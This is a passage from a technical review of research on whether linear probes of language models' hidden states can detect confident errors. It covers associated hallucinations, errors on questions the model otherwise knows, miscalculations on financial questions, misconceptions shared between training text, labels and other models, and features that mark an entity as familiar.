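The same probe on Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.63 and 0.92, and output probability scored 0.46 and 0.89. When the training errors included both types, the LLaMA probe's AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

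The probe's AUROC of 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is clearly above chance, so it picks up something that output probability misses. It read the last layer, while other studies got their best results from layers nearer the middle, so a probe placed elsewhere might do better. The result supports the claim in the paper's subtitle that internal states "mainly" reflect recall rather than truthfulness, but it does not show that they contain nothing else about correctness.

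In practice, though, a probe that scores 0.69 is a weak filter. With a cut-off of 0.5, the last-token probe caught 60 percent of associated hallucinations and wrongly flagged 32 percent of right answers. If those rates held for all of LLaMA-3-8B's right answers and associated hallucinations, the probe would flag about 845 of these hallucinations and 1,125 right answers. For unassociated hallucinations, the same cut-off caught 87 percent and wrongly flagged fewer than 8 percent of right answers.

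### Whether the labels guarantee the result

Cheang and colleagues find that attention from the subject matters for associated hallucinations, but they acknowledge that this is expected because the labelling uses that attention. For independent support, they cite two interventions that the labelling did not use, in which they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens and at the last token. Both changed the output strongly for right answers and associated hallucinations and much less for unassociated ones.

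The reply addresses only part of the objection. The subject's tokens can influence the prediction only through attention, so corrupting them and blocking attention from them disrupt the same route at different points. The probe on the subject's own hidden state is better evidence because that state comes before the blocked step, and the probe's AUROC still drops from 0.91 for unassociated hallucinations to 0.65 for associated ones. Page views are also better evidence because they come from outside the model.

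The labelling may also have influenced the AUROCs. Blocking the subject is more likely to cause a large shift when the model had concentrated its probability on one answer, so the threshold tends to select confident errors. This would partly explain why output probability performed poorly. The selection may also have helped the probe. All associated hallucinations exceed the threshold but only some right answers do, so a probe could use unusually strong dependence on the subject as a clue to error. Comparing associated hallucinations only with right answers above the same threshold would remove this clue.

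### Popular subjects and training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appeared in the training text, and divided the people into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, LLaMA-3-8B answered 5 percent of prompts correctly, 1 percent with associated hallucinations and 94 percent with unassociated ones. In the most popular group, the figures were 52, 14 and 34 percent. Associated hallucinations thus rose from about 1 percent of errors to 29 percent. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects, a larger share of the errors they see will be hard to detect with probes.

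The same pattern appeared when the team tried to teach LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. They replaced the false answers in 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with refusals, then fine-tuned the model on these and 1,000 unchanged correct answers. The model then refused 82 percent of new prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It refused only 28 percent of those that had led to associated hallucinations, close to the 29.5 percent refusal rate for prompts it had answered correctly.

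Training the model on associated hallucinations instead of unassociated ones barely helped. It refused only 33 percent of new prompts of the associated type and 23.5 percent of the unassociated type. Fine-tuning can change far more of a model than a linear probe can read, so this result makes it less likely that the probe failed only because it was too simple. But the team trained for one pass over 2,000 examples, and more data might have helped.

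### Errors on questions the model can answer

Confident errors may come from a false association the model has learned, but a model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly elsewhere. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these cases CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence".

An error must pass three checks to count. First, after seeing three solved examples, the model must answer the question correctly six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. Second, it must answer wrongly when the same question appears in a different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Third, its certainty in the wrong answer must exceed a threshold.

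They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it.

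In the main tests on Mistral-7B-v0.3 and its instruction-tuned version, between 10 and 40 percent of the errors exceeded the threshold. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made certainty a worse guide to correctness. About 20 percent of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base model and at least 0.9 in the tuned model. Gemma-2-27B made its errors with about the same certainty as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more.

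One rather artificial context in this study described a weak student taking a hard test and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more ordinary prompts, including requests for help and instructions to be accurate. The table shows three errors that models made after an instruction to be truthful.

| Model | Question | Usual answer | Answer after the instruction |
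|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Term for a solid with five flat faces | Pentahedron | Pentagon |
| Llama-3.1-8B | National animal of Greenland | Polar bear | Arctic fox |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Ocean that contains the Java Trench | Indian Ocean | Pacific Ocean |

The instruction may not be the sole cause, because these prompts also contained one solved example instead of three.

*HACK* sorts a model's errors by whether the model can give the right answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. The paper uses the term "certainty misalignment" for errors a model makes with certainty despite knowing the answer, which corresponds to CHOKE. Three base models, tested with four kinds of prompt, gave wrong answers to 3 to 14 percent of the questions whose answers they reliably knew. They were certain in 9 to 43 percent of these errors, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

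Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how common confident errors are. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, with realistic prompts and confidence measured by first-token probability, they occur on roughly 1 percent of the known questions in TriviaQA and 4 percent of those in Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. These figures are only estimates because the two rates come from overlapping but different sets of prompts.

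These errors recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the same model's confident errors under two different prompts overlapped by 41 percent on average (shared errors divided by all errors in either set), compared with 14 percent for random groups of its errors of the same size. But different models rarely made confident errors on the same questions. Among questions that two models both knew, their errors overlapped by only 9 to 16 percent, which suggests that most of these errors are not misconceptions the models share.

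To check whether the models had encoded the right answers, the team shifted the models' activations away from those typical of errors and towards those typical of right answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on TriviaQA questions classified as known, compared with 5 to 7 percent on questions the models had never answered correctly. The difference supports the classification, though most errors remained in both groups.

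### Why probes do better on these errors

Certainty-based methods are weak here because they accept any answer the model is certain of. *HACK* measured what share of these confident errors each method caught. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst, followed by methods based on sampling or entropy. Probes did better than both, and only slightly worse on confident errors than on errors in general. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training data to 65 percent gave an improvement of only 1 to 5 percent over existing methods. The published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also reports that a probe-based method did better than existing ones on such errors.

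This seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' results because the two kinds of error differ in whether the wrong answer is the one the model usually gives. If a model links Obama with Chicago so strongly that it gives Chicago as his birthplace however the question is worded, a probe that reads model belief will score the error highly. Llama-3.1-8B usually gives the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. If it answers "Arctic fox" instead, that conflicts with both the truth and its usual answer across contexts, so a probe for either truth or belief should give it a low score. Detecting errors of this second kind therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks truth rather than belief.

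The comparison does show that the probe detects more than whether the model knows the answer, because the model knew the answer to every question. The probes also worked on kinds of prompt they weren't trained on. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained with one kind of prompt performed within 5 percent of one trained with the kind used for testing, so it was probably not just recognising the wording of one prompt.

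The main weakness is that the researchers, as they acknowledge, provoked the errors with prompts chosen for the purpose. Errors in ordinary use may have other causes. Grading also matters when errors are this rare. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, a deliberately harsh filter for synonyms, spelling variants and similar near matches removed between 10 and 45 percent of the apparent errors.

### Confident errors in financial calculations

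In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested probes on errors that models made without provocation. The main dataset, FinQA, contains questions about excerpts from company filings. The models had to work step by step to find the relevant numbers and calculate an answer, such as the percentage change in a figure between two years. The three models, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered about 6,100 questions.

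Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. By this measure, 82 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers and 36 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's were confident. Between 15 and 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Confident errors made up 19 percent of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14 percent from Gemma-2-9B and 5 percent from Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states from two-thirds of the way through the layers, averaged over the answer's tokens. Wang compared it with four signals that take little compute. Three came from the output probabilities, and the fourth was the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. A trained combination of the four was a stronger baseline. Wang kept all questions about a filing in either the training or the test data, because splitting them inflated AUROC by up to 0.03 on the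 smaller dataset. The table shows AUROCs on confident FinQA answers only.

| Model | Best cheap signal | Cheap signals combined | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer beat the best single signal by 0.151, 0.151 and 0.131, and beat the combination by 0.120, 0.161 and 0.109. All six confidence intervals exclude zero. Excluding answers where the model declined to give a figure changed the lead over the best single signal by only about 0.01.

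The probe in the second-last column complicates the interpretation. It reads the last token of the prompt, so it can't be detecting a mistake in the calculation, yet it achieves most of the gain over the low-compute signals. Reading the answer adds 0.039 for Qwen3-8B, 0.040 for Gemma-2-9B and almost nothing for Llama-3.1-8B.

Some of the signal may not depend on what the model has learned. In a pilot with 800 FinQA questions, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random parameters, and the probe reached 0.625. It must have relied on features of the text, since that copy had learned nothing. The pilot covered all answers, not just confident ones, so the figure is only a rough baseline. Qwen3-8B's 0.766 is a substantial gain over it, while Llama-3.1-8B's 0.701 is a modest one.

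The results on a second set of financial questions, TAT-QA, are less clear. The probe's lead over the best low-compute signal on confident answers was between 0.06 and 0.12, but each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and two of the three intervals include zero. Training on one dataset and testing on the other lowered the probe's AUROC over all answers by 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the low-compute signals.

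### Whether slips in calculation leave a trace

A probe might plausibly detect errors in calculation more easily than false associations. During a calculation, the filing and earlier steps remain in the context, so the hidden states can carry information about both a result and the figures that contradict it. With a false association about Obama's birthplace, the prompt may contain nothing that contradicts it.

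Wang sorted the confident errors by comparing the model's written steps with the correct calculation. If revenue falls from 120 to 90, the change is −25 percent. An answer of 25 percent has the wrong sign, and an answer of −33 percent comes from dividing by the wrong figure, which Wang classes as a computation error. The model makes a selection error when it never uses one of the required figures, perhaps because it took one from the wrong year. Each table cell gives the probe's AUROC, then that of the combined low-compute signals.

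| Type of error | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.73, 0.56 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.74, 0.56 |
| Sign | 0.76, 0.55 | 0.74, 0.47 | 0.81, 0.61 |
| Selection | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.66, 0.57 | 0.73, 0.69 |

The probe's lead over the baseline signals is largest for computation and sign errors. For computation errors, the lead grows mainly because the baseline signals do worse, and the probe detects these errors about as well as it detects selection errors. Sign errors are better evidence that a slip leaves a trace, since the probe scores clearly higher on them than on selection errors in two of the three models. But most of the signal was present before the calculation began, and the probe gained little from reading the answer, which suggests that any trace of the slip is faint.

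The results for the two related Llama models are also closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. On associated hallucinations, Cheang and colleagues' last-token probe scored 0.69 with LLaMA-3-8B, and output probability scored 0.49. On confident financial answers, Wang's probe scored 0.70 with Llama-3.1-8B, and the best low-compute signal scored 0.55. Cheang and colleagues stress that their probe falls well short of reliable detection, while Wang emphasizes its advantage over the alternatives. The studies selected their errors differently, so the similar scores could be a coincidence. But they don't support the view that calculation errors are much easier to detect than associated hallucinations. A better test would be to train the same kind of probe on both types of error in one model, with errors matched for output probability.

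A probe can't repair confident errors like those Wang studied by choosing another sample, because all eight samples give the same wrong answer. It can still help decide which answers a person should check. Wang simulated a reviewer who had time to check 20 percent of all answers, starting with those that scored lowest. With Qwen3-8B, scores from the probe on the answer led the reviewer to 40 percent of the confident errors, compared with 38 percent for the probe that read only the question and the filing, and 23 percent for the model's own judgement of its answers.

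## Misconceptions shared by the training text, the labels and other models

Many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and a language model trained on their writing may repeat the claim every time it is asked. Such a misconception can reach a correctness probe in two ways. First, the claim may appear so often in the training text that the model's hidden state represents it like an established medical fact. Second, the person, dataset answer key or other language model used to grade the probe's training answers may share the error and mark the claim correct, so the probe learns to score it highly.

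### One myth on both routes

Suppose a probe's training data include 100 answers to health questions. Ninety are true and ten repeat popular myths, one of them about knuckles. The hidden states of the myths may look just like those of the facts, or they may differ, perhaps because the model has also read many texts that debunk the myths. The table shows the score that a fitted probe would give the knuckle answer. (A real probe, with its penalty on large weights, would only come close to 1.00 and 0.00.)

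| | Grader marks the myths right | Grader marks the myths wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Myths look like facts | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Myths look different from facts | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the hidden states for the myth and the facts differ, correcting the ten labels lowers the myth's score from 1.00 to 0.00. If they look the same, the score falls only to 0.90, the same as for the ninety facts, so anyone relying on the probe would still accept the myth. Relabelling therefore fixes errors that come from the labels but not those that come from the training text. Fixing the latter requires information that the hidden state lacks, such as from a medical reference or a model that learned something different.

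Testing with the same grader hides the problem. A probe that accepts all ten myths scores 100 out of 100 against the uncorrected labels, while a better probe that rejects them scores 90.

### Imitative falsehoods

The idea behind the training-text route goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the benchmark that contains the knuckle question. The paper defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has high likelihood under the model's training text. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1,241 × 123, which is 152,643, doesn't qualify, because GPT-3 had failed to learn multiplication and nothing in its training favoured that number. But when people often write that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a model predicts text well by repeating the claim. For an associated hallucination, the text only has to link two things, such as Obama and Chicago, without stating the falsehood.

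TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and discarded those that the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. GPT-3 had the best result in their main tests, answering 58 percent of the questions truthfully when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. A human participant with internet access answered 94 percent truthfully.

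The largest models in each family generally did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was only that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on questions with the same syntax that involved no misconception. This counts against the explanation that the questions, which were filtered using GPT-3, may have just exploited its trouble with odd wording. These results are for models from 2021 and don't show that larger models are less truthful today.

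The multiple-choice version of the benchmark is more directly relevant to probes. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to true and false reference answers, and no model did significantly better than random guessing. Output probability was therefore almost useless for finding the truth on these questions. A probe might do better, but showing this requires labels that correctly mark the misconceptions as false.

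### Disputed and outdated labels

Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers check their answer key. One saw a true and a false reference answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7. The other answered 250 questions, and 6 percent of these answers were false according to the key. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of the disagreements were the outside researchers' mistakes. With only 100 questions, the first result is also compatible with a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 3 to 14 percent.

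Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reported that the benchmark does contain incorrect reference answers. They also consider it saturated because it has entered models' training data. That creates a further difficulty for probes, since a hidden state could mark an answer as one the model has seen in the benchmark. (Wording can also give away some of the labels, which is a separate problem.)

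Other labels depend on how "truthful" is defined. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, and they record separately whether an answer is informative. A probe trained only on the truthfulness labels would learn to score evasions highly, so it would choose poorly among answers.

Labels can also become false after they are written. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer agrees with the training text but has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024. It would still match an answer key from 2022, so the training text and the labels would share the error. The correct answers to TruthfulQA's questions about what the law allows could change in the same way.

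### Falsehoods that people once believed

Discarded theories allow a cleaner test, because many people accepted them and hardly anyone now disputes that they are false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) collected such statements for 15 historical personas. One of Charles Darwin's is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. The paper compared these statements with falsehoods on similar topics that the same person would have rejected. A probe that responds to what people have widely asserted should score the once-believed falsehoods higher than the rejected ones.

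The probe was a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. The scores below are averages for Llama 3.3 70B before conversion to probabilities, so a negative score means "probably false".

| Statements | Score |
|---|---|
| True, and accepted in the person's era | +0.41 |
| False, but believed in the person's era | −1.10 |
| False, and rejected in the person's era | −0.97 |

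Falsehoods that people once believed had no advantage over the other kind. The hidden states still encoded past belief, since a second probe, trained to tell the two kinds of falsehood apart, was 95.2 percent accurate. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. This is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.023 in this case. The scores in the table are stronger evidence. The second probe may also have picked up differences in how the statements were generated, since one prompt asked for superseded theories and the other partly for fabricated events.

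The result shows less about misconceptions people still hold. Modern text mostly describes the aether as a mistake, so a model that follows the majority of its training text would reject it too. The knuckle myth is a harder case because many writers still assert it. The study also depended on language models for its labels. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements and Claude Opus 4.7 audited them, so a misconception common to both could have gone uncaught.

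Besides its warning about coherence and likelihood, the study notes that plausible old theories differ from the plain facts in the probe's training data. The format also differed, since the probe was trained on plain text but applied to statements inside a chat template. On held-out statements in that template, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B but was at chance level at layers 24 to 30, and several supplementary analyses use layer 30.

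The study also shows that training can shift a truth probe's scores. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a historical character's voice raised the scores of once-believed falsehoods by only 0.05. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave well beyond medicine, raised the scores of statements that deny historical atrocities by 0.41. The shift appeared even when the researchers retrained the probe for the altered model on correctly labelled facts. This is an example of training text shifting a probe's scores, although the denials still scored below the average true statement and the training was far from ordinary.

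### Whether another model would catch the error

If a model's own hidden states cannot reveal a misconception, a second model might, provided it doesn't share that misconception. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models share one. They compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, looking at the questions that both models got wrong.

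| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Two models that both get a HELM question wrong would choose the same wrong answer one third of the time by chance, because each question has three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

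Simhi and colleagues' finding that different models rarely made confident errors on the same questions is compatible with this. They measured how often two models fail on the same questions, whereas Kim and colleagues measured agreement only on questions that both had failed. Both quantities affect how many of one model's errors a second model would contest. If two models each answered 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be wrong on about 4 questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1. The second model would then contest about 19 of the first one's 20 errors. If they were instead both wrong on 12 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, the second would contest only about 13.

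Shared errors also get into the labels when one model grades another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated less accurate models, because shared errors counted as right, and underrated more accurate ones, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A probe trained on such grades would inherit both distortions. The danger is smaller when the grader is given a reference answer, as in Xi and colleagues' work on TriviaQA, because it then only has to compare two answers.

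Newer models also show the pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 305 questions with four options each. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. They report no chance level for this figure, and it may not be comparable with the 60 percent on HELM. If the figure is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, two models picking at random among three wrong options would average 67 percent, and a model that failed alone would count as 100 percent.

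A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, which beat 11 of the models but not the best one, at 90.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that polling several models does not help, but it does help anyone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which they take to mean that the group "knows" the answers, but 15 models guessing at random would reach 98.7 percent by the same measure.

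Some of the agreement may reflect faults in the questions. All 15 models failed five of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues classify one of these as ambiguous, one as a matter of contested doctrine and one as depending on a document that the models never received. If models agree on an answer to such a question that differs from the answer key, the key may need correcting.

### Agreement without a shared belief

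Two models can choose the same wrong option just because it is tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly wrong answers to each question converge, and calculated how much agreement that convergence alone would produce. They measured the similarity of two models' writing by how much shared structure a compression program found in their texts. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 the maximum, the most similar fifth of pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar fifth averaged 0.086.

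Some agreement therefore remains that tempting options don't explain. But the correction excludes the cases that are worst for someone who wants a second opinion. A second model would let through a wrong answer that attracts nearly every model, whatever the cause of the attraction.

Answer format can also produce agreement. If two models tend to guess "A" when they don't know, they will often be wrong together without sharing any misconception. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (July 2026), Ali examined a related pattern in which models tend to get the same groups of questions right or wrong together, which researchers might read as a sign of missing knowledge. Ali gave 24 models 500 exam questions four times each, moving the options to new letters every time. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the question.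 It depended largely on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81 percent of its replies in the original order. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model was right in all four orders, a marginal excess remained, linked to a few models, some of them near-duplicates.

Repeated samples from one model showed a similar artefact. The questions showed no detectable grouping in 12 runs with independent samples. Grouping appeared when all questions in a run shared a random seed (the number used to generate the random draws in sampling) or the solved examples in the prompt.

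Ali's results do not overturn those of Kim and colleagues, because whether questions tend to be missed together is a separate issue from whether models choose the same wrong option. Ali's test also has limited power. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time. But a preference for certain letters would inflate both measures, and rotating the options would show how much of the 60 percent on HELM is due to that preference. Ali also found that agreement with two larger models flagged errors by Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own samples did, so a second model can be a useful check even if it is not independent. Ali chose this analysis after seeing the data.

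### Probes on an observer model

A probe can also read the hidden states of one model, called an observer, while it processes another model's answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built such probes for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from passages found by a search. The observer reads the passages, the question and the answer, and writes nothing. A logistic regression on its middle-layer states, averaged over the answer's tokens, predicts whether the answer contains anything the passages don't support.

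The probes were trained on 15,090 responses in which human annotators had marked unsupported text. On 2,700 test responses by six models, the probes had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 for four observer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt. Pooling the test responses raises the probes' AUROCs somewhat, because the six models differ widely in how often they write unsupported text. For the largest observer, the AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled responses but averaged 0.857 when calculated separately for each model's responses.

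Because the observer needs only the text of an answer, one probe can serve many models, including closed ones. Leaving a model's responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. However, all six models date from 2023, and Rathmayr and colleagues did not compare the observer with a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. *Masked by Consensus* made that comparison for correctness and found that another model's states often work about as well, which supports using observers. The result also suggests that the two sets of states carry much of the same information, which would make an observer less likely to detect an error that it would make itself. Testing this would require scoring the observer's probe only on questions to which both models give the same wrong answer.

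Rathmayr and colleagues' probes detect whether an answer lacks support in the supplied passages, not whether it is false. If the passages include a reliable medical source, such a probe could catch the knuckle myth even if both models had learned it. But if the search returns a web page that repeats the myth, an answer repeating it counts as supported, and the probe can be expected to flag a correct denial.

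## Familiar subjects and popular answers as substitutes for correctness

A probe can predict whether an answer is right without detecting anything about the answer itself, because language models do better on subjects that appear often in their training text. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that the Polish model Bielik-11B answered correctly in 6 percent of samples about the Polish people and places with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and in 68 percent of samples about those with the most-viewed pages. A probe that only recognised familiar names would therefore do well at ranking these answers by correctness.

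A probe that tracks how familiar the subject is would fail where a well-known subject has a little-known attribute. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka found that small Bielik models identified famous athletes but invented achievements for them, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested how much a probe can predict from the question alone by training a small neural network on Llama 2 7B's hidden state at the question's last token. The network was about 80 percent accurate at distinguishing requests about BBC stories from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, from requests about stories from 2024. It was 84 percent accurate at predicting whether the model would hallucinate across 15 kinds of task. Using Mistral-7B's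 hidden states to predict Llama 2's errors lowered accuracy on question answering only from 82.6 to 81.0 percent. Most of the signal therefore concerned the questions, or knowledge that both models share, rather than anything specific to Llama 2.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the source of this signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

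x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each number aⱼ measures how strongly the direction dⱼ is present, and most of them are zero. Many of these directions, called features, correspond to a property that people can recognise.

The team had the base models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature, they subtracted the share of unknown entities that activated it from the share of known entities that did. The features with a large difference in all four categories were mostly in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

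To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to nearly 100 percent, and removing its direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model then invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature also weakened the attention that carries attributes from the name to the end of the prompt.

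*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model refuses to answer by default, and features for known entities suppress the refusal. In one of the paper's examples, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact in question, and the model may then guess.

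Ferrando and colleagues' definition allows the same failure, since a model can know two attributes of a player and be wrong about all the others. A correctness probe trained on questions about many subjects could perform well by relying on such features. It would then give high scores to the errors the model makes when its refusal is suppressed.

### Recognition before reliable facts

The Bielik study measured recognition and accuracy on the same names. Brzezinka tested four models on Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. Brzezinka asked each model to say in one sentence who or what each name was. A probe read the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model answered.

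For athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers about famous athletes twice, once by a strict standard and once by a lenient one that tolerated omissions and truncated sentences. An athlete counts as correct in the table only if all five answers passed. The last two columns use the lenient grades.

| Model | AUROC, famous against invented names | Correct of 42, strict | Correct of 42, lenient | AUROC, right against wrong among famous athletes | Same with shuffled labels |
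|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.99 | 0 | 6 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4.5B | 1.00 | 2 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 7B | 0.99 | 10 | 24 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 11B | 1.00 | 19 | 33 | 0.93 | 0.74 |

A probe on the smallest model's hidden states separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly, yet the model got no famous athlete fully right by the strict standard. The probe separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones equally well, so it wasn't just detecting made-up words. The strict counts are somewhat too low because answers stopped after 64 tokens and the grader could fail an answer for being cut off. But accuracy also rises steeply with model size under the lenient standard.

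Distinguishing correct from incorrect answers about the famous athletes was much harder, even for a probe trained to do so. With only 42 athletes and dozens of layers to choose from, chance alone can produce a high AUROC, as shuffling the labels showed. Only the largest model's AUROC of 0.93 is well above its score with shuffled labels. That result, which Brzezinka calls suggestive, is based on nine athletes with wrong answers.

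The models hardly ever acted on the information in their hidden states. They refused only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, two thirds of whom were obscure or invented, though the request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged refusals.

Brzezinka concludes that semantic entropy predicts correctness where recognition fails. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.87 for the 11B model across all 126 athletes, but a detector that measured only fame would do slightly better on that set. By the strict standard, the model was right about 19 athletes and wrong about 107, assuming that none of the 84 obscure or invented ones counted as right. A fame detector would rank each right answer above those 84 and, on average, above half of the 23 errors about famous athletes. Its AUROC would be (84 + 11.5) / 107, or 0.89, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones about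 famous athletes.

### Degrees of familiarity

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so the follow-up study used finer gradations of fame. Brzezinka drew 1,200 real Polish entities evenly from ten levels of Wikipedia page views, added 240 invented ones, and tested twelve models from four families. The probe learned to separate entities in the three most-viewed levels from the invented ones. If it measured degrees of familiarity, its score should also rise with page views among the real entities.

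The rank correlation between the score and page views ranged from 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 in PLLuM, a family built by training existing models further on Polish text, and was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Model size made little difference to the correlation within Qwen3, but the further training on Polish text raised it from 0.10 to 0.28 for one base model and from 0.19 to 0.36 for another. This supports the view that the score reflects exposure to the names.

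Probes on the largest model of each family separated real from invented names with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93. Spelling may explain part of this performance, because a classifier given only the letter sequences in the names reached 0.79.

Brzezinka also tested whether the signal depends on the language of the question. In six models, a probe trained on Polish questions and tested on English ones about the same names, or the reverse, kept 96 to 101 percent of its AUROC. On names it had not seen in training, the probe kept 98 to 100 percent for Bielik but only 74 to 93 percent for Gemma-4. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so only the wording around them changed.

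Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B refused questions, which made it possible to test whether familiarity affects refusal. Brzezinka subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones, then added multiples of the difference at layer 30 while the model generated its answers.

| Athletes | Direction of the push | Refusals before | Refusals after |
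|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Towards unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | Towards familiar | 73% | 0% |

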